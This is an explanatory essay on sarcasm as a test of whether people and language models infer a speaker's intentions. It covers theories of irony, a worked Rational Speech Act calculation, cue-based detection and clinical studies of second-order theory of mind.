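# Sarcasm as a test of whether language models infer a speaker's intention

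## What sarcasm asks of a hearer

A woman looking out at pouring rain says to her friend, "What lovely weather." She is being sarcastic. She does not think the weather is lovely or expect him to think so, and he understands that she is complaining. Psychologists and neurologists have studied such remarks for decades, because a hearer who knows every word can still misunderstand them. To understand this one, the friend has to infer what the woman believes and what she wants him to conclude from her saying otherwise. More recently, researchers have given similar remarks to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out whether they infer what a speaker intends or rely on clues in the wording.

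The literal meaning of her sentence is what the words mean in ordinary English, whoever says them, which here is that the weather is pleasant. The speaker meaning is what she intends to convey, that the weather is awful and perhaps also that her friend chose a bad day for a walk. In verbal irony, a speaker says something she does not believe and wants the hearer to notice that she does not believe it. Sarcasm is verbal irony that criticises or mocks, usually by saying something positive about something bad.

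Irony is a wider category than sarcasm. It includes friendly teasing and praise by apparent blame, as when a student who swore she would fail an exam gets the top mark and a friend tells her, "Yes, you're clearly hopeless." Understatement can also be ironic ("I think it may be drizzling", in a downpour), so the speaker need not mean the exact opposite of her words. Researchers have often blurred the two terms. Nakassis and Snedeker (2002), in *Beyond Sarcasm*, objected that research on irony, especially with children, had mostly used sarcastic insults and treated them as representative of irony in general. Vassolo, Bendersky and Alba-Ferrara (2025) still found that many studies of "irony" present people with sarcasm. Published results about irony therefore quite often cover only sarcasm.

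The rain helps the hearer. It is a contextual cue, a fact about the situation that conflicts with the literal meaning of the remark. For a brain-imaging experiment, Vassolo and colleagues drew pairs of cartoon scenes that shared a sentence, such as "I see you're paying attention!" The student is paying attention in one scene but not in the other, and the picture and the character's facial expression show whether the sentence is sincere. The facial expression is a paralinguistic cue, a signal from voice, face or gesture rather than from the words. Vocal cues of this kind are called prosody, which covers the pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality of speech. Most people could imitate a "sarcastic voice", and studies that describe one usually call it nasal, heavily stressed and displeased. Nakassis and Snedeker point out that speakers use many other tones for irony, including cheerful ones,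 and that a hearer can recognise irony without any special tone.

### One remark in three stories

The words and the rain are the same in each version, and only what the speaker knows changes. The hearer has always seen the rain from the window.

In the first story, the speaker has spent the morning in a windowless room, and the last forecast she heard was for sunshine. When she comes in and says, "What lovely weather," she is mistaken.

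In the second case, she has just come in from the rain and left her wet coat in the hall. She wants him to come for a walk, and she thinks he doesn't know it is raining because he has been asleep with the curtains drawn. When she tells him "What lovely weather," she is lying, though the lie will fail as soon as he looks outside.

In the third case, they are standing at the window together and she can see that he is looking at the same rain, so the remark is now sarcastic.

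| | What she believes about the weather | What she thinks he believes about it | What she wants him to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | It is fine | Nothing different from her | It is fine |
| Lie | It is pouring | He has no idea of the rain | It is fine |
| Sarcasm | It is pouring | He knows it is pouring | She thinks the weather is awful |

First-order inference means working out what the speaker believes or feels. It fills in the first column, which is enough to distinguish the mistake from the other two stories. It cannot separate the liar from the sarcastic speaker, because both hold the same belief about the weather and say the same false sentence. For that, the hearer needs second-order inference, which means working out what the speaker thinks or intends the hearer to believe. Both kinds of inference draw on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs,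 intentions and feelings to other people.

The hearer knows the truth in all three stories, but the speaker's remark is a lie only if she believes he doesn't.

A hearer who doesn't realize that a sarcastic speaker disbelieves her own words will think she is mistaken, as Vassolo and colleagues explain. If he realizes that she disbelieves them but not that she wants him to know this, he will think she is lying.

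Sullivan, Winner and Tager-Flusberg (2003), in *Can Adolescents With Williams Syndrome Tell the Difference Between Lies and Jokes?*, tested this last contrast. In one of their stories, a boy called Frank must clean up his dishes before he can go out with his friends. He leaves them on the table, where his grandfather sees them, but Frank says he did a really good job of cleaning up. In the lie version, Frank was in his bedroom when his grandfather looked at the table. In the joke version, he knows that his grandfather has seen it. Frank is not mocking anyone, so the joke is verbal irony rather than sarcasm in the strict sense. The experimenters read his remark in a neutral voice, so listeners had to rely on the story alone.

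Their listeners were 39 young people with Williams syndrome (a genetic condition in which language is a relative strength), Prader–Willi syndrome (another genetic condition) or intellectual disability of unknown cause. Nearly all of them recognised the lies, but only four classified both jokes correctly. The usual error was to call a joke a lie, and nobody made the opposite error. Oddly, 22 of the 39 had done well on a separate second-order question, about whether Frank knew that his grandfather knew, and the script reminded them of the answer just before they had to judge the remark. The groups were small, and people with developmental conditions may fail for reasons that others do not, but the result shows that a hearer can answer a question about the speaker's knowledge and still not use the answer to interpret the remark.

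The table sets out what makes a remark a mistake, a lie or a piece of sarcasm, but Nakassis and Snedeker warn against reading such an analysis as a description of what goes on in a hearer's head. They cite evidence that adults sometimes understand ironic remarks as quickly as literal ones, but also evidence for an extra stage of processing. Hearers might classify a remark correctly without considering what the speaker thinks they know.

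### Inference or cue matching

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word from the preceding words, using a very large body of text. They then train it further on questions and instructions paired with suitable responses. The first stage alone can teach a model a great deal, as *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows. A model can learn that dahlias are flowers from a sentence that begins with "roses, dahlias, and peonies" and goes on to mention being surrounded by flowers. It can also learn to link professors with men from many sentences in which the professor is "he". Both lessons help the model predict the next word, although the second reflects the texts it was trained on and is a poor guide to the gender of actual professors.

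Either kind of learning could produce good answers about sarcasm. People in novels and online arguments often say things they do not believe, and the next line often depends on who knew what. The friend at the window, for example, fetches his sunglasses if he believes the remark but groans if he takes it as sarcasm. A model that kept track of the characters' beliefs would predict these lines better, so training might well produce something that functions like second-order inference.

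But a system can also use shortcuts on the same texts. Certain phrases ("oh, great", "just what I needed") appear in sarcastic remarks far more often than chance would predict. These are surface cues, features of wording or sound that tend to accompany sarcasm and that a system can use without considering the speaker's mind. A system can treat context the same way, with a rule that praise for something bad counts as sarcasm. The rule gives the right answer when the two friends are at the window together, but it also labels the mistake and the lie as sarcasm, because the words and the rain are the same. On a test where nearly every remark that clashes with its situation is sarcastic, though, the rule would score about as well as the full inference.

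Nakassis and Snedeker studied a version of this problem in six-year-olds. A child who has heard a lot of sarcasm might have learned only that nice words about a bad performance are really nasty, or might have learned more broadly that when words do not fit the situation, the speaker may mean something else. To tell these apart, they wrote stories in which a character boasts and then fails, or doubts herself and then succeeds, and another child comments on how it went. The first lesson would help a child understand sarcasm aimed at the failed boaster, but not an ironic compliment to the successful doubter. The children did as well on the compliments as on the insults. Overall, they gave an ironic reading to about 51 per cent of the remarks that clashed with events and about 4 per cent of those that fitted, compared with 87 and 2 per cent for adults. Most of the children answered consistently,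 and they divided evenly between those who took the clashing remarks literally and those who took them ironically, so the 51 per cent was not the result of guessing.

This is weak evidence against the narrow lesson, since there were only sixteen children and each heard just one of the two kinds of story. It isn't evidence against the broader lesson, which may itself be only a rule about mismatches. The experimenters chose not to test whether the children had worked out what the speaker thought the hearer believed.

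People who build sarcasm detectors also complain that a single model gives a verdict with little explanation of how it got there. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) presents a system that instead has several language models separately assess the literal meaning, the context, what people would normally expect, and the speaker's intention. A formula scores the gap between the literal evaluation and the expectation, and a simple statistical model combines that score with one for intention to give a probability of sarcasm. In the designers' tests, both scores were essential to good detection. Dividing the work makes the verdict easier to inspect, but the intention score still comes from a language model, and that model, too, may have recognised the usual signs of an intention without inferring one.

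Some brain damage impairs a person's grasp of sarcasm while leaving literal language largely intact, a pattern neuropsychologists call a dissociation. This would be hard to explain if understanding sarcasm just took more of the skill that decodes ordinary sentences. This led to the proposal that sarcasm might show whether a language model has anything beyond a command of literal language. But the inference from patients to models is unsafe, because an ability that depends on working out what others think in people might depend on something else in a system trained on billions of sentences, many of them sarcastic. Models therefore have to be tested directly to find out whether one that interprets a sarcastic remark correctly has worked out what the speaker believes and wants the hearer to believe, or has matched cues that usually go with sarcasm.

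Whether models infer intention matters to developers, who want their systems to act on what users mean. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells them to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. In one of its examples, an assistant misunderstands a request to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the user's files there. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the corresponding document from the AI company Anthropic, asks the company's model, Claude, to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, while someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably does not want new content.

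The three stories apply here almost unchanged. Suppose a user writes, "Wonderful, the backup worked perfectly," and the log shows that the backup failed. If she is mistaken, the assistant should tell her. If she is being sarcastic, she already knows and wants the backup fixed. If she hopes the assistant will copy the sentence into a report for a client, it should not do so. The assistant cannot tell which response is right just by noticing that her words contradict the log.

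OpenAI tells its models to ask for confirmation before any consequential step when a user may have made a slip, such as leaving out a "not", or when an instruction seems to conflict with what the user otherwise wants. That helps only if the model detects a possible problem. After an agent has removed the wrong folder, its user might type, "Great, why not delete the rest while you're at it." She is not giving an instruction, but the agent could not tell that from the grammar of the sentence.

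## Two routes from the words to the sarcastic meaning

A hearer can get from "What lovely weather" to the complaint behind it by inferring what the speaker believes and wants (the intention route) or by matching cues (the cue route). Most theories of irony describe the intention route, though they disagree about what the hearer has to work out.

### What the hearer has to represent

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect one another to follow maxims, such as being truthful and relevant. When the woman at the window praises the rain, she flouts the maxim of truthfulness so openly that her friend can't think she is trying to deceive him. He assumes she is still trying to tell him something, looks for something she could sensibly mean, and arrives at the opposite of what she said. So he has to represent that she doesn't believe her words and that she wants him to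 see this.

In *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, Kao and Goodman (2015) object that this doesn't explain how the hearer gets from the broken maxim to the right meaning, or why a rational speaker would ever say the opposite of the truth. Metaphors break the same maxim. In an example from *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers* (Mazzarella and Pouscoulous, 2023), a diner who calls a restaurant "a trap" says something plainly false without being ironic. Some ironic remarks are also true. In *A Unified Theory of Irony and Its Computational Formalization*, Utsumi (1996) imagines a mother whose son has made a half-hearted attempt to clean his room. She tells him that she loves children who keep their rooms clean, which is no doubt true.

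Grice later wrote that irony is "intimately connected with the expression of a feeling, attitude or evaluation". Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson built their theory on that attitude. On their echoic account, an ironic speaker repeats someone else's thought, or one she had earlier, to show how little she thinks of it. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous illustrate this with a bad lunch at a restaurant that Diana recommended. "The food is really succulent!" Nausicaa tells Richard, who is eating the same food and already knows it is bad. To understand her, he has to recognise the thought as Diana's and see that Nausicaa finds it ridiculous. The account also covers ironic questions, which have no opposite. If Nausicaa asks whether Richard remembered to get the restaurant's business card, she is echoing her own earlier hope that the place would be worth another visit.

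A sarcastic speaker can echo a thought that nobody has spoken aloud. *Neural substrates of sarcasm* (Uchiyama, Seki and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a mother who finds clothes strewn around her son's room and asks how he always keeps it so tidy. She is echoing the belief that he ought to keep it tidy.

The echoic account of irony requires something for the speaker to echo, while a theory of opposite meanings does not. *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony* (Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber, 1984) used this difference in a reading test. When a speaker who had found her way said "We are definitely lost!", readers more often took the remark as ironic if the story had earlier included "We are getting lost!" That fits the echoic account, but it shows only that an earlier remark helps. A defender of the account can also find something for almost any sarcastic remark to echo, since nearly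 everyone hopes for good weather and tidy rooms. Ironic praise is a harder test. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous accept "The food is really tasteless!" as irony about a good meal only if it echoes an earlier thought, such as the cook's warning about his own cooking. Nakassis and Snedeker's stories for six-year-olds happened to include such a thought, because the child who succeeded had first doubted herself.

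Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued in *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984) that the speaker pretends to be someone with poor judgement addressing an uninitiated audience, and intends her real listener to discover the pretence. The woman at the window would be playing someone foolish enough to call a downpour lovely, talking to someone foolish enough to agree. Her friend has to represent both imaginary people and the woman's attitude towards them.

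Mazzarella and Pouscoulous set aside the dispute between the echo and pretence theories, because on either theory the hearer has to recognise that the speaker is distancing herself from an idea. To do that, they argue, he must think she has considered the idea and judged it false or irrelevant. They also observe that an ironic speaker does not always need a hearer who knows the truth, which weakens the usual contrast between sarcasm and lying. The woman at the window knows that her friend can see the rain, but Nausicaa could praise the food ironically to Diana, who enjoyed it, and Diana could tell from her face or voice that she didn't mean it. The speaker only needs to let the hearer notice that she doesn't believe what she is saying.

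Utsumi thought that all of these theories confused what irony is with how hearers recognise it. On his account, irony needs a situation in which the speaker expected something, the expectation failed, and she feels bad about it. An ironic remark displays this situation indirectly, by alluding to the expectation, breaking some rule of sincere conversation, and hinting at the feeling. A mother who says "I'm disappointed with the messy room" is in such a situation, but she is not being ironic because she states her feeling outright.

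To recognise irony, though, a hearer needs to detect only two of the three signs (the allusion, the insincerity and the hint of feeling), as long as nothing in the situation rules out the third. In Utsumi's example, a woman called Candy bakes a pizza because she is hungry, and her husband eats all of it. When she says "I'm not hungry at all," he can hear the irony even if he had no idea that she was hungry and so doesn't know that the sentence is false. The rule also predicts that people will sometimes hear irony where the speaker intended none, which psychologists have observed. The signs are facts about the speaker's mind, although the rule looks a little like a checklist of cues. For example, a hearer who knows that a speaker has seen only a sunny forecast can rule out disappointment, even if it is raining and her words don't fit the weather at all.

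### A model that calculates the speaker's intention

Kao and Goodman built a mathematical model of the intention route. It is a Rational Speech Act model, in which a listener interprets a remark by asking what sort of speaker would have chosen it. The model has three levels. The first is an imaginary literal listener, who believes whatever he hears. The second is a speaker, who picks her words by their likely effect on the literal listener. The third is the pragmatic listener, who represents the real hearer and reasons backwards from the words to the speaker.

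Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) prove in *(RSA)^2* that the basic version of the model cannot produce irony. A literal listener who hears "terrific" gives no probability to terrible weather, so a speaker who wants to say that the weather is terrible never uses the word. The pragmatic listener knows this, so when he hears "terrific" he rules out terrible weather, even if he can see a blizzard.

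The way round this came from earlier work on exaggeration, in which the speaker may have a goal other than describing the facts. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) gives the example of someone who says she paid a million dollars for a cup of coffee. The listener does not believe the price. He concludes that she wants to show she is annoyed, and that the coffee was probably expensive. Kao and Goodman's listener likewise works out the speaker's belief, her feeling and her goal together:

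L(s, A | u) ∝ P(s) × P(A | s) × Σ P(q) × S(u | s, A, q)

*u* is the remark, *s* is the state of the weather, *A* is the speaker's feeling about it and *q* is her goal. The sum runs over all the goals she might have. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. P(*s*) is how likely each state of the weather was before she spoke, and P(*A* | *s*) is how likely each feeling is in that weather. The last term, S, is the chance that a speaker who believes the weather is *s*, feels *A* and has goal *q* would choose *u*. It depends on how much probability the literal listener would give, after hearing *u*, to the truth about whatever she wants to convey. Another parameter sets how strictly she picks the most effective remark. Kao and Goodman's best fit for it was 1, which makes her chance of making a remark proportional to that probability.

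In an invented example, the weather can be terrible, ok or terrific. The woman has seen the rain, so her friend assigns a probability of 0.60 to her believing that the weather is terrible, 0.39 to her believing that it is ok and 0.01 to her believing that it is terrific. People have strong feelings about terrible or terrific weather 90 per cent of the time, and about ok weather 10 per cent of the time. She is equally likely to want to state the weather or to show how strongly she feels. The words "terrible", "ok" and "terrific" are each literally true of one kind of weather, and all take the same effort to say.

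If she says "terrific" to describe the weather, she must believe that the weather is terrific. If she wants to show a strong feeling, "terrific" and "terrible" work equally well, because a literal listener who hears either one will think it 90 per cent likely that she feels strongly, compared with 10 per cent for "ok". She therefore says "terrific" with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9), or about 0.47. If she wants to show a weak feeling, the probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.1), or about 0.09.

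A speaker who believes the weather is terrible feels strongly about it nine times in ten. When her goal is to show how strongly she feels, she therefore says "terrific" with probability 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 0.09, or about 0.44. She has that goal half the time, so the overall probability is 0.22. The same steps give 0.06 for a speaker who thinks the weather is ok and 0.72 for one who thinks it is terrific, because she would also say "terrific" when her goal is to describe the weather. Her friend multiplies each of these probabilities by how likely he thought that belief was before she spoke, then scales the results to add up to one.

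| What she believes about the weather | Chance that she says "terrific" | She has seen the rain: before and after the remark | She has seen only a good forecast: before and after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible | 0.22 | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.10 → 0.05 |
| Ok | 0.06 | 0.39 → 0.15 | 0.30 → 0.04 |
| Terrific | 0.72 | 0.01 → 0.04 | 0.60 → 0.91 |

When she has seen the rain, the word "terrific" makes her friend more confident that she thinks the weather is terrible. He is also about 97 per cent sure that she was showing her feelings rather than describing the weather. When she has seen only a good forecast, he takes the remark literally. The remark and the rain are the same in both cases, so the difference in his interpretation comes from what he thinks she believed beforehand.

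The listener also uses her words, rather than relying on the rain alone. If she had seen the rain and said "ok", he would assign a probability of about 0.90 to her thinking the weather is ok. Kao and Goodman ran the same check on their own model and got the same result.

The listener reaches the sarcastic meaning mainly because the speaker may have the goal of showing how strongly she feels. Without that goal, if she can only be stating the weather, he is certain that "terrific" means terrific. Giving her the goal of showing whether she is pleased does not help much. *Let's Talk (Ironically) About the Weather*, a later machine-checked version of Kao and Goodman's model, puts the chance of a positive feeling at 1 per cent for terrible weather, 50 per cent for ok and 99 per cent for amazing. With those figures in the invented case, and pleasure in place of strength of feeling, the listener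 who hears "terrific" gives a probability of 0.84 to ok and only 0.05 to terrible, so he thinks she is exaggerating. A literal listener can't learn from a cheerful word that the speaker is miserable, but he can learn that she feels strongly, since people feel strongly about both extremes. Her real listener can then use the rain to work out which extreme she has in mind.

Kao and Goodman tested the full model, with five kinds of weather and all three goals, against people's judgements. First, 49 people looked at nine pictures of the weather and rated how someone seeing each view would judge it and feel about it. Then 59 others saw the same pictures and read that a person looking out of the window with a friend had called the weather terrible, bad, ok, good or amazing. This second group judged what the speaker really thought and felt. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at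 0.86 for the weather and 0.96 for whether the feeling was positive or negative. Without the strength-of-feeling goal, the second correlation fell to 0.79.

That is a close fit, but much of it comes from the pictures. A simpler model that ignored Ann's words still reached 0.84 on whether her feeling was positive or negative. Kao and Goodman also set three adjustable numbers in the full model to match these same answers.

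The model explains how an ironic word can be informative, which answers half of the complaint against Grice, but it does not explain why a speaker would prefer an ironic word to a literal one. In the model, a speaker who wants to show a strong feeling about the rain picks "terrific" exactly as often as "terrible". Kao and Goodman acknowledge that they left out echo and pretence, which might explain the preference.

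The model also cannot distinguish sarcasm from lies. The liar who left her wet coat in the hall believes the same thing about the weather as the sarcastic speaker, so the listener in the invented case would interpret her remark the same way and be 97 per cent sure that she was showing her feelings. To detect the lie, he would need to consider whether she wants to mislead him and whether she thinks he can see the rain. But the speaker in the model considers only an imaginary listener who believes everything she says. The model therefore infers what she believes, feels and wants to convey, but it does not include the second-order inference about what she thinks the real listener knows.

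Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues object that models with motives require a designer to list the speaker's possible motives in advance. A teacher who calls a struggling student "really sharp" may be frustrated, trying to be funny, or using a stock phrase. Their model instead infers a rhetorical strategy, such as irony or exaggeration. Under the irony strategy, "amazing" means terrible. The listener interprets the remark under each strategy and averages the results, weighted by how likely each strategy is given the remark and the situation. On the same pictures of the weather, this matched people's interpretations at least as well as models with motives did. But the model needs the probability that a remark is ironic as an input, and a system could get that number from cues.

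### Adding up the cues

The cue route looks for signs of sarcasm without imagining a speaker. The most familiar cue is a positive word about something negative. *Interpreting Verbal Irony* (2019) gives the example of someone who calls pictures of people holding animal carcasses "so flattering". Other cues include exaggeration and a drawling voice. A simple system gives each cue a weight, adds up the weights of the cues present, and calls the remark sarcastic if the total is high enough.

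Suppose a positive word in a bad situation counts for 2, an extreme word for 1 and a drawl for 1.5, and a remark needs 2.5 to count as sarcastic. "Terrific", said in an ordinary voice while it pours, scores 3 whether it comes from the woman who has seen the rain or the woman who has seen only the forecast, so the system classifies both remarks as sarcastic. Changing the weights can't separate the two remarks, because they have exactly the same cues. Such pairs of speakers are therefore useful for finding out which route a language model takes.

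A real mistaken speaker would probably not drawl, so a system that can hear her voice may do better in practice. A designer could also get the correct total by adding a negative weight for "the speaker hasn't seen the weather", but the system would first have to determine whether that feature applies. A story might mention a windowless room, loud rain on a roof, or a text message from someone standing outside. Working out what the speaker knows from such details is first-order inference, and it has to happen before the weights can be summed.

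The mismatch can mislead even when both people know all the facts. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous point out that Diana might sincerely tell Nausicaa that the food was succulent. Nausicaa has just eaten it and thought it was horrible, so the remark clashes with everything she knows about the meal. But she shouldn't conclude that Diana is being ironic, because people's tastes differ.

In many ordinary situations, though, adding up cues works very well. Kao and Goodman also asked people how ironic each of Ann's remarks was. A formula accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the ratings using only whether her word was positive or negative, whether the weather was good or bad, and how the two combined. Ann and her friend were always looking at the weather together, so the experiment never included a speaker who was mistaken about it. Such a case would have shown which route people were taking.

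The effects of context and tone of voice on sarcasm ratings are only partly additive. Nakamura, Matsui and colleagues (2022), in *Context-prosody interaction in sarcasm comprehension*, had 22 adults imagine singing in an opera, either very well or badly off-key, and then hearing a friend call their performance superb. On a scale from 1 to 7, praise in a flat voice scored 2.44 for sarcasm after a good performance and 5.48 after a bad one. A negative tone raised the ratings by 1.47 after a good performance and 1.34 after a bad one. A positive tone lowered them by 1.07 after a good performance but by only 0.08 after a bad one.

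In a later version of his theory, Utsumi had predicted that the effects of context and voice would add up. If they did, a warm voice should have made the praise sound more sincere by about the same amount in both cases. The limits of the scale don't explain the difference, because listeners could easily have rated the praise for the off-key singer below 5.48. A friendly tone seems to do little to make praise sound sincere when the listener knows it is undeserved. A designer could add a term to the weighted sum for this combination of cues, and perhaps more terms for others.

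### Using both routes

Many psychologists think that people combine the two routes. *It's Fascinating Research* describes the constraint-satisfaction account, in which a hearer uses several kinds of evidence at once, including tone of voice, the clash between the words and the situation, and what he knows about the speaker. He settles on the interpretation that best fits all the evidence, and he can consider an ironic meaning without first rejecting the literal one.

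Each piece of evidence supports some interpretations and counts against others. When it is raining, the word "terrific" favours both sarcasm and an honest mistake. If the hearer knows that the speaker has just come in with a wet coat, that counts heavily against a mistake. If he knows that she has spent the morning in a windowless room, that counts heavily against sarcasm. A drawl would still favour sarcasm, and he might start to wonder whether someone had told her about the rain. What she knows is therefore one constraint among several, and it can change how he interprets the others, whereas in a weighted sum a drawl adds 1.5 whatever else is true.

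Mazzarella and Pouscoulous describe experiments in which people found the same remark more sarcastic from a comedian than from an English professor. Another study found that the speaker's occupation mattered most when the situation did not make clear whether the remark was sarcastic. These results support the idea that people combine evidence, but they do not show that people infer the speaker's beliefs. Hearers may expect jokes from comedians without any insight into a particular comedian's mind, so occupation can work as a cue like any other.

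The account is also hard to refute, because it does not specify in advance how much each constraint should count. If hearers ignore what a speaker knows, a supporter can say that the constraint was weak on that occasion. *Children's Processing of Written Ironic Praise and Ironic Criticism* (2026), an eye-tracking study of how children read ironic remarks, reported results that were compatible with the account but could not test its mechanism directly. Kao and Goodman's model was easier to refute. It would have counted against the model if people had taken "terrible" on a sunny day to mean that the weather was merely ok.

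People may understand irony in more than one way. Katsos and Kissine (2025), in *No one-to-one mapping*, argue that the word "irony" names a relation between what a sentence means and what the speaker means by it. When a teenager rolls her eyes and tells her father "Nice T-shirt", the two meanings are opposed, but that does not determine how he gets from one to the other. Katsos and Kissine interpret the experiments as showing that whether hearers consider the speaker's perspective depends on the situation and on traits of the hearer, such as age and autism. The father may need only the eye-roll to recognize the sarcasm. If his daughter had said it over the phone, he would have to consider whether she had seen the T-shirt.

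## Whether people need second-order inference to understand sarcasm

A father can recognise his daughter's sarcasm from an eye-roll without working out what she thinks he knows. If people often rely on such cues, correct answers about sarcastic remarks are weak evidence of second-order inference. The belief that sarcasm measures this kind of inference comes mostly from studies of autistic people, young children, and patients with damage to the right side of the brain.

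### The link with false-belief tasks

Psychologists usually measure theory of mind with stories about false beliefs. In a first-order task, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box without her knowing, and the child must say where she will look for it. A second-order task involves one person's belief about another person's belief. For example, John wrongly thinks that Mary thinks the ice-cream van is at the park, and the child must say where John will go to find her.

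Happé (1993), in *Communicative Competence and Theory of Mind in Autism*, used theory-of-mind tasks to test predictions from relevance theory, the general theory of communication that Sperber and Wilson developed alongside their account of irony. She argued that a hearer needs no theory of mind to understand a simile, first-order theory of mind for a metaphor, and second-order for irony, because an ironic speaker expresses a thought about someone else's thought. In three experiments, she gave figurative remarks to able autistic young people and a comparison group. Autistic participants who passed first-order tasks understood metaphors, but only those who passed second-order tasks understood irony. Mazzarella and Noveck (2021), in *Pragmatics and mind reading*, write that the results fit the predictions well but imperfectly.

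Metaphor is a useful comparison because, like sarcasm, it is usually literally false. If autistic people simply had trouble with sentences that are not literally true, they should have found metaphor and sarcasm equally hard.

In 1991, Ellen Winner and Sue Leekam used evidence from children to argue that people need second-order inference to understand irony. In their account, irony and white lies differ in the speaker's second-order intention, since a polite liar does not want the hearer to know that her words are false. Among children aged five to seven, the ability to reason about second-order mental states predicted who could tell irony from white lies, but an ironic tone of voice did not. Eva Filippova and Janet Astington later tested children aged five, seven and nine. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous report that scores on a second-order task predicted how well these children understood irony,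 even after allowing for age, memory, vocabulary and sensitivity to tone of voice.

In *Distinguishing Lies from Jokes*, Winner, Brownell and colleagues (1998) played lies and ironic jokes to adults with right-hemisphere damage and to healthy controls. As in the two versions of the story about Frank and his dirty dishes, the lies and jokes differed in whether the speaker knew that the listener knew the truth. The patients did worse than the controls at distinguishing lies from jokes and on one of two measures of second-order belief. In both groups, people who did well on the second-order measures also tended to distinguish lies from jokes.

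Children who fail this kind of test usually call everything a lie, whereas the patients were as likely to call a lie a joke as to call a joke a lie. Sullivan and colleagues take this as a sign that the patients had lost an ability rather than returned to a childish strategy.

A later study, *Theory of mind and the right cerebral hemisphere* (Griffin, Friedman and colleagues, 2006), found a similar weakness using cartoons instead of sarcasm. It showed 30 cartoons to 11 patients with right-hemisphere damage and 20 controls. Some of the jokes depended on a physical event, others on a character's ignorance, and others on one character exploiting another's ignorance. The patients had particular trouble with second-order attributions. Their scores on questions about mental states were not reliably related to general measures of cognitive impairment, although their scores on the control questions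 were.

All this shows that the two abilities tend to go together. If second-order inference is strictly necessary, nobody should be able to tell lies from jokes without it. In Sullivan and colleagues' study of young people with developmental conditions, 38 people were cross-tabulated on both tests: 17 passed only the second-order questions, 17 passed neither test, four passed both, and nobody passed only the test of lies and jokes. This fits the prediction, but only four people passed the test of lies and jokes. Since 21 of the 38 passed the second-order questions, all four would have been among them about one time in twelve even if the two abilities were unrelated.

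Both sets of questions were also about the same stories. A listener who forgets who saw the dirty dishes may get both wrong, however good his theory of mind is. Winner and colleagues based their task on an earlier version of this one, so lapses of memory or attention could also explain part of the correlation they found.

### Managing without it

Weak language skills can also make a person fail both kinds of test, since both usually use stories. Yakura (2023) notes in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability Using a Psychiatric Screening Tool* that studies comparing autistic and typically developing children often did not match the groups on general language ability. Mazzarella and Noveck cite a 2005 study by Courtenay Norbury in which false-belief scores no longer predicted understanding of metaphor once she controlled for knowledge of word meanings. That undermines the middle step of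 Happé's scheme. Language is a less convincing explanation for failure to understand irony, because Filippova and Astington controlled for vocabulary, and one screening test for what was then called Asperger syndrome relies on the fact that some children understand metaphors but not sarcasm.

*Atypical pattern of irony comprehension in autistic children* examined ironic compliments and ironic criticisms separately, and only the criticisms count as sarcasm. Among the autistic children, understanding of criticisms was correlated with language ability and first-order theory of mind. Second-order theory of mind was correlated only with understanding of compliments. A missing correlation in 24 children is weak evidence, especially when 18 of them did very badly and the other six were at ceiling. Still, if the result holds up, ironic praise would be a better test of second-order inference than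 sarcasm.

Some people may understand irony before they can pass a second-order task. Romina Angeleri and Gabriella Airenti reported in 2014 that children could grasp ironic intent before age five, when they are only beginning to pass first-order tasks. Annette Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues found in 1995 that half of their participants with Williams syndrome understood both metaphor and sarcasm, but none of the 16 whom Sullivan and colleagues tested could classify both jokes correctly. Sullivan and colleagues suspect that the earlier experimenters read the sarcastic remarks in a natural voice. People with Williams syndrome might be good at hearing attitudes in a voice even if they are poor at reasoning about beliefs. But it is unclear from the published methods which voice the experimenters used, or whether the people who understood sarcasm were the ones who had passed the second-order task.

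Mazzarella and Noveck offer a way to defend the premise against such cases. People may have a special ability for working out what speakers mean, partly separate from the one they use to predict where Sally will look for her marble. Someone could then fail the ice-cream van task and still infer what a sarcastic speaker intends. But if so, false-belief tasks would no longer show who can make that inference, and the correlations that support the premise all depend on those tasks.

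Passing second-order tasks does not guarantee that someone will understand sarcasm. *The Strange Stories Test* describes adults with high-functioning autism or Asperger syndrome who had all passed standard second-order tasks. When they explained why characters had said things that were not literally true, they mentioned thoughts and feelings, but often ones that did not fit the story. They tended to focus on the remark in isolation. Similarly, about half of the explanations that Sullivan and colleagues' participants gave for the joke stories only compared the child's words with the facts.

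### Tone and face as shortcuts

People without any such difficulty also avoid the effort of reasoning about beliefs. For *Context, facial expression and prosody in irony processing*, Deliens, Antoniou and colleagues (2017) filmed short conversations in French. In one, a friend tells George she knows he likes chemistry and hates physics, then asks whether he would like a physics book as a gift. In the ironic version, he replies that yes, she knows how much he likes physics. Viewers had to click on the book George really wanted. The experimenters cut the friend's opening remark from some videos, and the actors either used an ironic voice and expression or kept them neutral.

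Voice and face were much less reliable cues than the conflict between George's words and his known tastes, but they let viewers respond faster. Deliens and colleagues conclude that hearers prefer a quick, fallible signal to slower reasoning from context. The accuracy comparison is not quite fair, because the friend's opening remark reveals the answer, so a viewer could ignore George's reply and still click on the chemistry book. This flaw doesn't explain why people responded faster when they had an ironic voice or face to go on.

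In one experiment, a puppet faced an apple and an orange and said, "I just love apples." Only its voice showed whether it was being ironic. When it was, participants picked the fruit it really wanted less than 60 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Yet they took no longer to choose than they did with literal criticisms.

*Perspective-taking and frugal strategies* (Deliens et al., 2017) reports that listeners judging whether a remark was sarcastic were biased towards their own perspective within the first three seconds. When the voice was plainly ironic, they did not use the context to work out anyone else's perspective. In those cases, they identified the sarcasm correctly without second-order inference.

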